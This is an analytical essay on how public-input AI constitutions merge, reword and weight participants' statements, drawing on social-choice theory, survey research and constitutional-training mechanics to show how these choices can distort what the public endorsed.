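| 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% |

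A statement that barely passed the 2023 cut-off had about 85% agreement in each opinion group. Joining three such statements guarantees only that at least 55% of each group agrees with all three, which is a majority but gives a GAC of only 0.30.

Organisers can use the same arithmetic to tell which statements they can join without asking anyone again. To be sure of passing the 2023 cut-off, a compound of two statements needs about 92.5% agreement with each statement in both groups, which is a GAC of 0.86 per statement. A compound of three needs 95%, a GAC of 0.90 per statement. The three statements merged on people with disabilities scored only 0.83, 0.85 and 0.87. If both groups agreed with each statement at the same rate, the compound's GAC could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.83.

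Where a merged principle's support falls in its possible range depends on who withholds support from the parts. It will be near the top if the same few people withhold support from almost everything, and lower if different kinds of people object to different parts, which is more likely when the parts are in tension. Votes from people who saw every part would show where it falls, but there were too few such votes in 2023.

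The limits also look better if organisers count objections instead of missing agreement. Huang and colleagues calculated a polarisation index for each statement, and the median of 0.25 means a gap of 75 percentage points between the agree and disagree shares. A typical statement might therefore have had 84% agreeing, 9% disagreeing and 7% passing. If three statements like this were joined, at most 27% of people would have disagreed with one or more of them, and the rest would have agreed or passed on all three. So a typical compound would be unlikely to provoke majority opposition, even if its consensus score fell well below the cut-off.

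### When each part wins and the pair loses

With less popular statements, a majority can support each part while only a minority supports both. For example, three voters might consider the two statements that the 2023 team joined into a principle on understandable and concise answers. A student wants long, simple explanations, an engineer wants short answers and doesn't mind jargon, and the third voter wants answers that are both simple and short.

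| Voter | Easily understandable? | Concise? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Third voter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, illustrate what philosophers call the discursive dilemma with a court of three judges. The court should find a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two judges think the contract was valid and two think the defendant broke it, but only one judge thinks both. The defendant is therefore liable if the court votes on each question separately, but not if it votes on liability directly.

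In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the measure would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, so every condition has majority support, but all three vote against the sacrifice.

List and Pettit describe a group's choice between following the majority on every question, at the risk of holding inconsistent views, and staying consistent by overruling a majority on some question. They prove that any procedure that shares certain basic features with majority voting faces the same conflict.

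Organisers who merge statements after a vote infer the group's approval of the whole from its approval of the parts, as the court does when it votes on each question separately. A fresh vote on the merged text is like a direct vote on liability, and it can produce the opposite result.

Keeping the parts as separate principles doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the model is meant to follow the whole list. In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker show that the winning combination of answers in a referendum can be the one that the fewest people voted for. They found a real case in Los Angeles County, where none of 1.8 million voters was on the winning side of all 28 propositions in 1990. This is less surprising given that 28 yes-or-no questions allow 268 million combinations.

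The public constitution has 75 principles. If each had 85% support and people's answers were unrelated, only about one person in 200,000 would agree with all of them. The real answers were surely related, so the share would be higher, but the votes still don't show approval of the document as a whole.

Separate principles still have two advantages over a compound. Each one is credited only with the support its own sentence received. The training method also applies one principle at a time, so a compound always imposes both requirements together. If the principles are separate, a person who rejects conciseness can still get what they wanted whenever the model applies the principle on being understandable.

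### "Kind, honest, objective and helpful"

The 2023 team built this principle from three statements, which asked for an AI with these qualities:

1. kindness, honesty and helpfulness
2. kindness, honesty and being "only objective to the truth"
3. kindness alone

No statement includes all four qualities. All three include kindness, two include honesty, and helpfulness and objectivity appear once each. People who agreed with the third statement, which includes only kindness, gave no view on the other three qualities, so their votes can't count as support for the merged principle.

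Votes on the first two statements are more informative, because anyone who accepts both has accepted all four qualities. If each had 90% support, between 80% and 90% of people would accept all four. But a moderator following the Polis advice on statements with two ideas would have split both before the vote. Someone who agreed with the first may have cared mostly about helpfulness and barely noticed the rest.

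The wording of the second statement also changed. "Only objective to the truth" is an odd phrase that probably means the AI should be loyal only to the facts. "Objective" alone can also mean neutral between opinions. A person who wants a chatbot to say plainly that vaccines don't cause autism might accept the original and worry about the merged version.

The team's last change was to turn the principle into an instruction to choose the response that is "most kind, honest, objective, and helpful". Someone can agree that an AI should be kind without wanting the kindest possible response. The team used this template throughout, so single-quality principles have the same problem. It is worse in a compound principle because one response often can't rank highest on all four qualities. If a user shares a clumsy wedding speech and asks whether it is ready, the kindest response may be to praise it,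 while the most helpful one lists what to fix.

The team could have avoided these problems by keeping "The AI should be kind" and dropping the other two statements. The public constitution already has separate principles for honesty, objectivity and helpfulness. Kindness was the only quality that participants had endorsed in a statement of its own, but the constitution includes it only in combination with other qualities.

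### What a change of wording can do

Survey researchers call a question that asks about two things at once double-barrelled, and textbooks advise against using one. Menold (2020), in *Double Barreled Questions*, tested the effects in two randomised experiments. Some people answered the double-barrelled question, and others answered a version with only one of its two subjects. Average answers differed between the versions, and so did the statistical relationships between questions, so the versions did not measure quite the same attitude. At least one of the single-subject versions was a more valid measure than the double-barrelled question.

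People also took no longer to answer the double-barrelled questions, and sometimes answered them faster. Menold concludes that they may think about one of the subjects and disregard the other. The limits above describe how many people agree with every part of a compound principle when they consider each part separately. If voters respond only to the part they notice most, support in a direct vote on the compound could be higher than that, or even higher than support for its least popular part.

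Even a wording change that seems to preserve the meaning can move a lot of votes. The best-known example is replacing "forbid" with "not allow". In an American experiment from around 1940, 54% of people with an opinion said they would forbid public speeches against democracy, but 75% of those asked instead whether to allow them said no. Later studies mostly found a gap in the same direction, though its size varied a lot between questions.

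*Not forbidding isn't allowing* reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults that point to an explanation. Indifferent people don't want to endorse either forbidding or allowing something, so they answer no whichever question they are asked. A no to forbidding the activity counts as support for it, and a no to allowing it counts as opposition.

Some AI principles are worded alike but permit different behavior. A person who doesn't care whether a chatbot takes a view on alcohol might agree that it should not encourage drinking, but not that it should discourage drinking, because only the first rule permits a neutral answer. The 2023 team handled one such pair well by keeping the principle of discouraging self-harm separate from the principle of not encouraging it. A coder who treated the two as duplicates would have counted people who wanted the chatbot to stay out of the matter as wanting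 it to intervene.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, in which people judged the same situation described in positive or negative terms. When different people saw each version, moral judgments differed between the two wordings by an average of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, made the estimate smaller.

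A shift of that size would lower agreement from 85% to about 70%. If it happened in both opinion groups, the GAC of a statement at the cut-off would fall from 0.72 to 0.50. Most edits to AI principles probably have a much smaller effect, because researchers who study framing choose descriptions that they expect to matter. But a principle near the cut-off can fall below it if rewording lowers agreement by only one or two percentage points.

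### Faithful editing or a threat to validity

One view is that merging is ordinary editing, which careful people can do without changing what the public said. Huang and colleagues defend their edits by pointing to their three independent coders and minimal rewording.

The example merge in the main text supports this view fairly well. One statement was a request for "thoughtful and truthful answers" and another for help with information "in an honest manner". The merged version is a request for information in the most thoughtful, truthful and honest manner. "Truthful" and "honest" are close to synonyms, so only "thoughtful" is new to people who supported the second statement, and few of them would object to it.

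The other view is that merging threatens the validity of the whole exercise, meaning how well it captures the public's preferences about AI behaviour. Huang and colleagues accept this criticism. They write that selecting, merging and rewording statements all introduce "researcher degrees of freedom", choices that can affect a result even when the researchers don't intend to. They present their precautions as ways to reduce the threat, and suggest that future projects repeat the analysis with different choices to see how much the result changes.

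The precautions mostly protect against a careless or biased editor. If three colleagues agree on a sentence, it probably doesn't just reflect one person's pet concern, but their agreement doesn't show that the voters would accept it. Keeping rewording to a minimum doesn't help much when two statements are combined either, since joining them with "and" changes hardly any words.

The faithful-editing view is therefore convincing for paraphrases and for compounds whose parts are popular enough to pass the test above. For other compounds, it relies on a guess about who disagreed with what. It is weakest for general principles, where the original votes set no lower limit on support for the merged principle. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a high-level principle but disagree about how to apply it.

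OpenAI faced the same problem in 2025, when it turned participants' rankings and explanations into proposed changes to its Model Spec. It lists as a limitation that it did not directly check the final proposals with participants, so its interpretation may not match what they meant.

OpenAI did run an indirect check on the proposals that a researcher wrote by hand. It used a reasoning model to classify participants' written explanations as supporting the intent of each change, contradicting it or not addressing it. This can catch proposals that contradict what people wrote. But an explanation of why one response was better may provide little information about a general rule, and OpenAI concedes that moving from one to the other "is not an exact science". The research team also kept revising proposals during internal review, where staff considered safety policy and product plans that participants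 hadn't seen.

OpenAI says that finding out whether people endorse a proposed change would require going back to them and asking about it and its effects on the model's behaviour. This is a stricter test than a vote on the text, and a sensible one, because a person can like the word "objective" but dislike the answers a model gives when it tries to be objective.

### Keeping a wording, publishing the record or voting again

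The easiest remedy is to keep one participant's sentence, with the votes it received. This works well for paraphrases, but when statements only overlap, it is better to keep several and accept a longer list.

Organisers can also publish the merge record and let people object. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews critics of AI mediation and concludes from them that endorsement isn't enough. Participants must also be able to trace how a system has represented their contributions, and to contest and reshape the result. A merge record makes tracing possible, but contesting also requires a deadline, a place to object and someone who has to reply.

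However, a published record can't show that the majority who don't object accept a merge, because few participants will come back to search a table for their own statement. Objections will come mainly from people with strong views or a lot of free time.

The most direct remedy is a ratification vote on the final text. This takes more time and money, and the organisers may have to give up a principle they like. Several research projects have asked people to judge a synthesised text in this way, and their results give some idea of what to expect.

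### How synthesised texts fared when people judged them

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues asked small groups in the UK to write their opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model wrote 16 candidate consensus statements. A second model predicted how much each person would agree with each statement, and the system selected the statement with the highest predicted approval across the group. The participants then rated it on a seven-point scale.

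Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed this into the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It adds a round of criticism:

1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion.
2. The system drafts many group statements and predicts how each person would rank them.
3. It holds a simulated election with those predicted rankings and shows the group the leading drafts.
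4. The participants rank these drafts, and then write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
6. They choose between the winning first draft and the winning revision.

The election rule has a property called independence of clones, which means that nearly identical drafts can't split the vote and let a less popular draft win. Organisers need the same protection when they ask people to choose between several wordings of a merged principle.

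*Generative Social Choice* (2023) tested a set of statements, rather than a single one, on people who had not helped produce the set. The researchers matched each statement with 20 members of this new sample to maximize the average rating.

| Project | What people compared the text with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | The best opinion written by a person | People preferred the synthesised text more than 65% of the time |
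| Tessler and colleagues | Their own original opinion | The final text expressed their current view best in 66.6% of rounds |
| Tessler and colleagues | A text by a human mediator | People preferred the machine's text 56% of the time |
| Tessler and colleagues | The first draft, before criticism | People preferred the revision 64% to 68% of the time |
| *Generative Social Choice* | A baseline set of statements, rated separately | The generated set did at least as well at every level of the scale |

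The first two rows are the most relevant because they compare a synthesised text with the originals. They show that a group can find a merged text more acceptable than anything its members wrote. But in a third of rounds, people still thought their own opinion expressed their view better. In 30.1% of rounds, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's, so part of the result reflects persuasion rather than faithful summary.

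These results probably overstate how well merging would work for AI principles. The questions were divisive, and each original was one person's paragraph, which others in the group had no particular reason to like. Statements that survive a Polis vote already have about 85% agreement or more, so a merged version could lose far more agreement than it could gain.

Both systems also selected their texts by predicted approval, which ordinary editors don't do. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. Organisers who merge by hand could do something similar by drafting three or four versions of each principle and letting participants choose.

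Bakker and colleagues sometimes left one or two people's opinions out of the material that the model summarised, without telling the group. Those people were more likely to disagree with the result than the people whose opinions the model used. This may be the most useful finding for anyone who merges statements, because it means that people whose requests are dropped are more likely to vote against the merged text, even if it still reads well.

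Criticism before the final vote can repair some of this. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people in the minority on a question made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts and 0.36 in the revisions. To check that people didn't prefer the revisions simply because they had put work into them, Tessler and colleagues ran another 50 groups. Everyone wrote criticisms, but the machine used the criticisms for only some of the new drafts. People ranked those drafts higher.

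*Generative Social Choice* suggests that a text can also represent people who had no part in it. Even with the weaker baseline set of statements, 50 participants said they were represented "exceptionally" and 28 "excellently", and only three chose a rating below "well". But each participant rated the statement that the researchers had matched them with, whereas a constitution applies every principle to everyone, including principles that suit somebody else.

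In collective dialogues, often held on platforms such as Remesh, participants answer open questions and vote on each other's answers. These dialogues can also end with a vote on the final text, as the one with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders did. That vote measures support for the final text. To learn how much support was lost in the merging, organisers would have to ask people about the original statements again at the same time.

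Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a group statement because they think a fair process produced it, even if they don't fully share its view. That is a good reason to accept a constitution, but in any of these processes, a high score given for that reason is weaker evidence that the text describes what people want.

### Designing a ratification vote for AI principles

A basic ratification vote in 2023 would have required little extra work from voters, because only 26 merged principles needed votes. If 139 people had voted on all of them, each principle would have had as many votes as the average original statement. That is 3,614 votes, less than a tenth of the 38,252 cast in the main vote. The survey company could have supplied a similar sample, so the organisers wouldn't have had to find the same people again.

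A more informative design would randomly assign people to vote on either the merged principles or all the original statements behind them. The second group's answers would show directly how many people agree with every part, and comparing the groups would show whether the merged wording gained or lost support. With 400 people in each group, a difference of about five percentage points would be distinguishable from chance. But the 26 merged principles came from 64 statements, so this design would require 36,000 votes, almost as many as the original experiment.

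A sensible compromise is to use the full design only for doubtful merges, such as compounds whose parts are in tension and principles more general than their sources. Organisers can identify many of these compounds in advance from the arithmetic on joint support. For close paraphrases, an ordinary vote on the merged sentence is enough, and organisers who are short of money could skip the vote.

Votes on general principles need extra care because people readily agree on vague rules such as "be fair". Organisers should therefore put concrete examples next to each principle. For "The AI should not help anyone deceive others", they could show voters one response that helps plan a surprise party and one that refuses, and ask which follows the rule and which is better. If most people think that refusing follows the rule but prefer the response that helps, the rule is too broad.

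People should also vote on the text that the model will receive. Voting for "The AI should be kind" is not quite the same as voting to have the model choose the kindest response. Huang and colleagues showed participants the more natural wording because it was clearer, so organisers may need to show both versions side by side.

Before the vote opens, the organisers should announce what will happen to a merged principle that fails. The obvious fallback is to restore the original statements, which already have votes of their own. Without such a rule, the organisers would have to decide after seeing the result whether to reword, drop or keep the principle, and each choice would again be an edit that nobody had voted on.

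## How repeated ideas gain or lose weight in training

Repetition still matters after the vote because training applies the principles one at a time. An idea that appears in seven principles affects more of the training data than an idea that appears in one, regardless of how many votes each received.

### How training draws a principle

In their 2022 experiment, Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for each of the two stages of constitutional training. In the first stage, a model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response, criticises its answer in light of a principle, and rewrites it. It does this four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. In the second stage, a model compares two responses under a principle drawn at random for each comparison. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these comparisons with people's judgements of helpfulness to train a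 preference model, which scores responses. They then trained the chatbot to write responses that score well.

"Randomly" most naturally means that every principle has the same chance, although the 2022 paper doesn't state this explicitly. Huang and colleagues say they trained their models "exactly as described" there, and they mention weighted draws only as an alternative they could have used. So the draws in 2023 were almost certainly uniform, and an idea's weight was the share of principles on the list that expressed it. If the 2023 training used as many comparisons as the 2022 training, each of the 75 public principles was used for about 2,440 of them.

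### Duplicates left in the public constitution

Seven of the 75 principles concern truth or misinformation. By their numbers in the published list, they ask for the response that:

- is as reliable, honest and close to the truth as possible (2)
- gives information in the most thoughtful, truthful and honest manner (11)
- is as truthful as possible (16)
- is most grounded in facts and as accurate as possible (26)
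- least endorses misinformation or expands on conspiracy theories or violence (43)
- is least intended to provide misinformation (44)
- adheres most closely to facts rather than opinion (62)

The principles strictly about truth make up 9.3% of the list, while the single principle on accessibility for people with disabilities makes up 1.3%. A broader count of truth would add the principles on being kind and honest (39), not deceiving users (54), not giving information without confidence in it (68), and being open and honest (72), for a total of 11 principles, or 14.7%.

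Other ideas appear twice. One principle favours the response that shows a knowledge of boundaries, and another favours the response that most respects personal boundaries. A third is against encouraging hatred or bigotry, and a fourth is against promoting hate speech or harmful ideologies.

Based on the merge table, about 13 of the roughly 113 statements that passed the consensus cut-off became the seven truth principles after merging, and three became the accessibility principle.

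| List | Truth | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|
| About 113 statements, before merging | 13 (11.5%) | 3 (2.7%) |
| 75 published principles | 7 (9.3%) | 1 (1.3%) |
| 69 principles, if the seven became one | 1 (1.4%) | 1 (1.4%) |

One reason the team merged similar statements was to keep repetition from giving ideas arbitrary weight. But it merged the statements about accessibility completely and those about truth only in part, so the ratio of truth statements to accessibility statements rose from about 4:1 to 7:1. Partial merging can therefore distort the weights more than leaving the list alone.

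The Standard constitution has the same feature on a larger scale. Its last 15 principles, about a quarter of the list, mostly concern the AI's own desires or the danger it poses to humanity. The public constitution has perhaps four on these subjects. Huang and colleagues estimate that the two constitutions overlap by roughly 50%, but they count concepts, so the estimate doesn't reflect how many principles each constitution has on a subject.

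### Which share is right

There is little reason to treat either 9.3% or 1.4% as the correct weight for truth. Reaching 1.4% would mean merging principles that require different behaviour. A chatbot that unknowingly repeats an error breaks the principle on accuracy (26) but not the one on intending to misinform (44). One that gives an honest opinion breaks only the principle on facts over opinion (62). Of the seven truth principles, only 2 and 16 come close to requiring the same behaviour, and merging those two would leave six truth principles out of 74, or 8.1%.

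But the 8.1% also reflects how finely participants and coders happened to divide the subject, not how important it is. They could also have split accessibility into several principles, such as using plain language, working with screen readers and not being condescending. Truth ended up counting for seven times as much as accessibility because of a series of decisions about wording, without anyone deciding that it should.

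### What a larger share changes

A larger share matters most when principles conflict. Suppose a user with a learning disability asks how vaccines work. Response A is precise but dense, and response B is simple but slightly inaccurate. Under each of the seven truth principles, the model gives A a 90% chance of being the better response. Under the principles on accessibility and on easily understandable answers, it gives A 10%. Under the other 66 principles, which favor neither response, it gives A 50%.

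The basic version of the method trains the preference model to predict these probabilities, so the model learns roughly their average. Over all 75 principles, the average is 52.7% for A. If the organisers merge the seven truth principles into one, the average over the resulting 69 principles is 49.4% for A, and the preference switches to B.

The actual shifts may be smaller, because a model doesn't really become neutral when a principle is irrelevant. In the C3AI test, for example, the judge usually picked the same response even under a principle meant for a different question. Much of what the preference model learns may therefore come from the judge's general standard for a good answer.

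A principle with a small share of the training can still change a model's behavior if no other principle opposes it. Huang and colleagues asked both of their models for a very scary story about death. The Standard model wrote one and the Public model declined. They link this difference to a single public principle, to choose the response that is least scary. They had designed some prompts to bring out such differences, so the example doesn't show how common these effects are.

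The Public model also showed less social bias than the Standard model on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on accessibility may explain the improvement on disability. It is hard to be sure, because there was only one model per constitution and the list included several other principles on fairness.

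Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles in the first stage of training and found no significant effect on how harmless the rewritten responses were. This is weak evidence about public lists, because the principles in the study all concerned harmlessness and many were quite similar, so changing their number hardly changed the content of the list.

The choice of prompts may matter more than the list of principles. If 1% of the 182,831 prompts concerned disability, the model would apply the accessibility principle to about 24 of them. Merging the seven truth principles would raise that number to 26, while doubling the disability prompts would raise it to about 49. Huang and colleagues used the same harmful prompts for both models and acknowledge that prompts tailored to the public principles might have been better.

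### Drawing principles by level of consensus

Huang and colleagues note that instead of merging statements, they could have kept them all and sampled each one in proportion to its group-aware consensus or another measure of support.

The 275 statements had an average GAC of 0.64, so their scores add up to 176. The most popular statement, at 0.96, would get 0.55% of the draws. The median statement, at 0.70, would get 0.40%, and the least popular, at 0.04, would get 0.02%.

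Weighted draws would remove the sharp difference in treatment between statements just above and just below the cut-off. The statement on not having definite answers to everything narrowly made it into the constitution, but it would be drawn only about 0.4% more often than the one on knowing and respecting all religions, which narrowly missed. Views with minority support would also keep some influence.

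However, much of the training would then use rules that many people reject. The 113 or so statements that passed the cut-off had scores between 0.723 and 0.96, so they account for 82 to 108 of the 176 points. The statements that failed would get the rest, between 38% and 54% of all draws. The failed statements include both the one that puts the common good first and the one that puts individual liberty first, so the model would follow each in different comparisons.

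Weighting by consensus also doesn't correct for repetition. The three statements on disability would together get 1.4% of the draws, while a single statement with the same level of support would get about 0.5%. The organisers would still have to identify the near-identical statements and decide whether they should share one weight.

### Independence of clones

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem in elections. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) opens with an election for class treasurer from Tideman's childhood. Tideman was running against Michelle and nominated her best friend, Charlotte, to split Michelle's vote. Tideman won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

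Tideman defines candidates as clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with one of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether one of the remaining clones wins, or whether any particular candidate outside the group wins. Choosing the candidate with the most first-choice votes fails this test because clones split their support.

The Borda count fails in the other direction. Each candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below them on each ballot. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. A wins by 3 points to 2. Now add B2, a near-copy of B that everyone ranks just below B:

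| Ballots | A | B | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters: A, B, B2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two voters: B, B2, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins by 7 points to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

With an approval cut-off like the one in a Polis vote, each statement passes or fails on its own votes, so a copy of one statement takes no points from another. Tideman warns that approval voting isn't independent of clones in general, because a voter might approve only their favourite of two similar candidates. Polis participants have less reason to do this, since they vote on each statement separately, though some may choose "pass" when they see a repeat.

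With a fixed number of places, a repeated idea can again displace a different one. Suppose three statements score 0.90 for honesty, 0.85 for privacy and 0.80 for accessibility. With a cut-off of 0.75, all three pass, and so does a second honesty statement that scores 0.89. With only three places, the second honesty statement displaces accessibility. The 2023 team avoided this by counting repeated ideas only once towards its 95. But a cut-off only determines which statements are included, and each extra copy that passes still takes a share of the draws.

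Two wordings of a principle are perfect clones only if every voter ranks them next to each other, which rarely happens. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how close a pair comes, for example by the share of voters who don't rank the two together. With four or more candidates, none of three well-known clone-independent rules fully protects against even slightly imperfect clones. But in data from Scottish local elections, figure skating and small deliberation groups, removing one of a pair was less likely to change the winner the closer the two were to being clones. A clone-independent rule is therefore still a good choice when organisers ask people to rank several wordings of a principle, but it doesn't guarantee that removing a near-identical wording will leave the winner unchanged.

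### Near-duplicates among compared responses

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard algorithm gives each answer *x* a reward *r*(*x*), and looks for the rewards that best predict those choices with this formula:

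$$P(x_1 \text{ preferred to } x_2) = \frac{e^{r(x_1)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + e^{r(x_2)}}$$

If everyone has the same preferences, the reward-learning algorithm recovers their rewards given enough data, even if some answers are duplicated. If people disagree, no single set of rewards fits everyone, and the algorithm instead ranks answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the data, much like a Borda count. Adding near-copies of one answer then changes the mix of answers that the others are compared with, which can change their ranking.

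The paper's case study shows this with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also played the people choosing between them:

| Share of simulated annotators | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

Procaccia and colleagues collected 1,000 choices, then made a second set of 1,000 in which some descriptions focused on restaurants, a topic nearly identical to food. The standard algorithm gave the highest reward to romance when trained on the first set and to art when trained on the second.

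A simple calculation reproduces the switch. If the annotators always follow their stated tastes, 70% prefer romance to art, 70% prefer art to food and 60% prefer food to romance. Counting a topic's win rate against itself as one half, the average win rates are:

| Topic | Three topics | Restaurants added | Food and restaurants share one weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 0.533 | 0.500 | 0.533 |
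| Art | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| Food | 0.467 | 0.475 | 0.467 |

Art usually beats food, and food usually beats romance, so adding a second food topic helps art and hurts romance. The extra food descriptions barely help food itself.

The last column shows the idea behind the remedy. Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-copies divide a region between them, so each counts for less. The algorithm multiplies each comparison's importance by the weights of both answers. In the case study, this kept the rewards for all three topics roughly the same with and without the restaurant descriptions.

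The paper proves that under this method, the effect of adding a copy of an answer on the learned rewards approaches zero as the copy gets closer to the original. The proof assumes that every pair of answers is compared enough times and that people place similar value on answers with similar embeddings.

The case study shows what can happen but does not estimate how often it does. Romance beats art, art beats food, and food beats romance, so a small change in the mix of tastes can easily alter the winner. The winner would be harder to change in a population that mostly agreed, like the participants in 2023. Procaccia and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common clones are in practice, and they note that answers to a plain request to describe Paris might not divide so sharply by topic.

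### What carries over to lists of principles

The Paris result doesn't transfer directly to a constitution, because the model compares responses, not principles, and each principle acts as an annotator. Repeating a principle is therefore like asking the same type of annotator twice, which always helps the response that annotator prefers, even when there is no cycle and no responses are similar. Weighting the responses by how unusual they are wouldn't correct this effect.

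The weights would also need changes before organisers could apply them to principles. In one of the paper's illustrations, three options sit at three corners of a square, and the one at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy at (0.9, 1) gives the pair a similar total of 0.42, but the copy gets 0.395 and the original only 0.025. If these were two wordings of one principle, the choice of wording would matter far too much.

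An unusual principle would also get a large weight because it has no close neighbours. The public constitution includes a principle on having the least jealousy towards humans and another on being more convenient. Few people would want either to count several times as much as the principle on being truthful. Ordinary embeddings can also place a principle close to its opposite, and the two would then share a weight as if they were copies.

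### Keeping every wording and sharing the weight

Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, study a problem closer to the one a constitution poses. They consider a news feed that picks posts at random from a pool, which someone floods with variations of one message. If every post is equally likely to be picked, adding 75 variations to a pool of 75 posts gives that message half the feed. Training that draws principles at random from a list works in much the same way.

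Their solution keeps every post but makes similar posts share their chance of selection:

1. Choose a distance, and link all posts that lie within it.
2. Put posts in the same class if they have exactly the same links, counting each post as linked to itself.
3. Give every class the same total weight, and divide it equally within the class.
4. Repeat for all distances up to a chosen maximum, and average the results.

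Suppose a list has two wordings of a principle about truth that are 0.1 apart, and one principle on accessibility that is 0.8 from both. The organisers group principles into classes using a cutoff distance, and average the resulting weights over cutoffs from 0 to 0.5. At cutoffs below 0.1, all three principles are in separate classes and each gets a third of the weight. At higher cutoffs, the two truth wordings share a class, so they get a quarter each and accessibility gets half. On average, each truth wording gets 27% and accessibility gets 47%. Accessibility would get 33% if the truth wordings never shared a class, and 50% if they always did.

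Averaging over many distances means organisers don't have to decide exactly where a duplicate ends and a new idea begins. It also limits what a campaign can gain from near-copies. Berriaud and colleagues prove that the total weight of a group of near-copies has an upper limit that doesn't depend on how many there are. To exceed that limit, a campaign has to write messages that really differ from each other.

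The approach suits questionnaires as well as feeds. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives the example of voting advice applications, which ask people about their political opinions. If several questions cover nearly the same issue, that issue can dominate the result.

For a constitution, the main benefit is that organisers can set wording and weight separately. If the seven truth principles shared one weight, each would get 0.2% of the draws and together they would get 1.4%, the same as a single merged principle. But they would keep their original wording, and the model would still learn from the difference between not lying and sticking to facts. People can also group the principles by hand, which avoids relying on embeddings. This seems to address the team's worry about arbitrary weight better than merging the text does, although nobody seems to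 have trained a model on a public constitution this way.

### Whether repetition shows what people care about

Sharing the weight among repeated statements, like merging them, discards information about how often people think of each idea unprompted. If far more people think of truth than of accessibility, giving truth more weight may be what the public asked for.

However, the final list is a poor source for that information, because its 13 truth statements are the ones left after moderators removed duplicates. The original 1,127 submissions would be better, provided the organisers count authors instead of statements and check the voting record to see who had already voted on a similar statement.

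Small differences in the count also mean little. If two ideas are equally likely to occur to people and nine people each submit one of them, a split of six to three or wider happens by chance about half the time. With 16 people, a split of 13 to three or wider happens by chance only about 2% of the time, so a real count of 13 to three would be fair evidence that truth comes to mind more often.

The number of people who raise a concern doesn't measure how serious it is for them. Most people don't depend on a screen reader and won't think to ask for chatbots to work with one, but an inaccessible chatbot is useless to someone who needs one.

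Repetition is also easy to manufacture. Berriaud and colleagues describe paid accounts that post on command and campaigns disguised as grassroots support, and point out that generative AI can now produce thousands of variations of a claim at negligible cost. Someone who wanted the AI to put obedience to the law above other things could submit 20 paraphrases of "AI should be law-abiding". A consensus cut-off would give limited protection, because voters would sincerely agree with most of them. If all 20 passed and nobody merged them, the idea would have 21 of 95 principles, or 22% of the draws, up from 1.3%.

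Some organised repetition is genuine. When US agencies invite comments on a proposed rule, advocacy groups often give their supporters a template, so an agency can receive thousands of nearly identical letters. If the senders are real, each letter shows that somebody agreed with the text and took the trouble to send it. Such a letter is closer to an agree vote than to an independent submission, because the group chose the subject and the words. Organisers of an AI consultation could treat these letters as support for one statement.

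Campaigns were less of a risk in the 2023 experiment because a survey company recruited the participants. In a conversation that anyone can join, it would be risky to let the number of submissions affect the weights at all.

Asking people what matters to them is a more reliable way to find out. After the vote, organisers could give a representative sample the list of ideas and have each person divide 100 points among them. Training would then draw each idea in proportion to its points, with the draws split evenly among the idea's wordings. If truth got 12 points and accessibility got four, each of the seven truth principles would come up in 1.7% of comparisons and the accessibility principle in 4%.

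The grouping could still influence the answers, since people may give more points to a subject that takes up several lines on the ballot. Organisers could check for this by showing half the sample one line for truth and the other half several lines, then comparing the totals.
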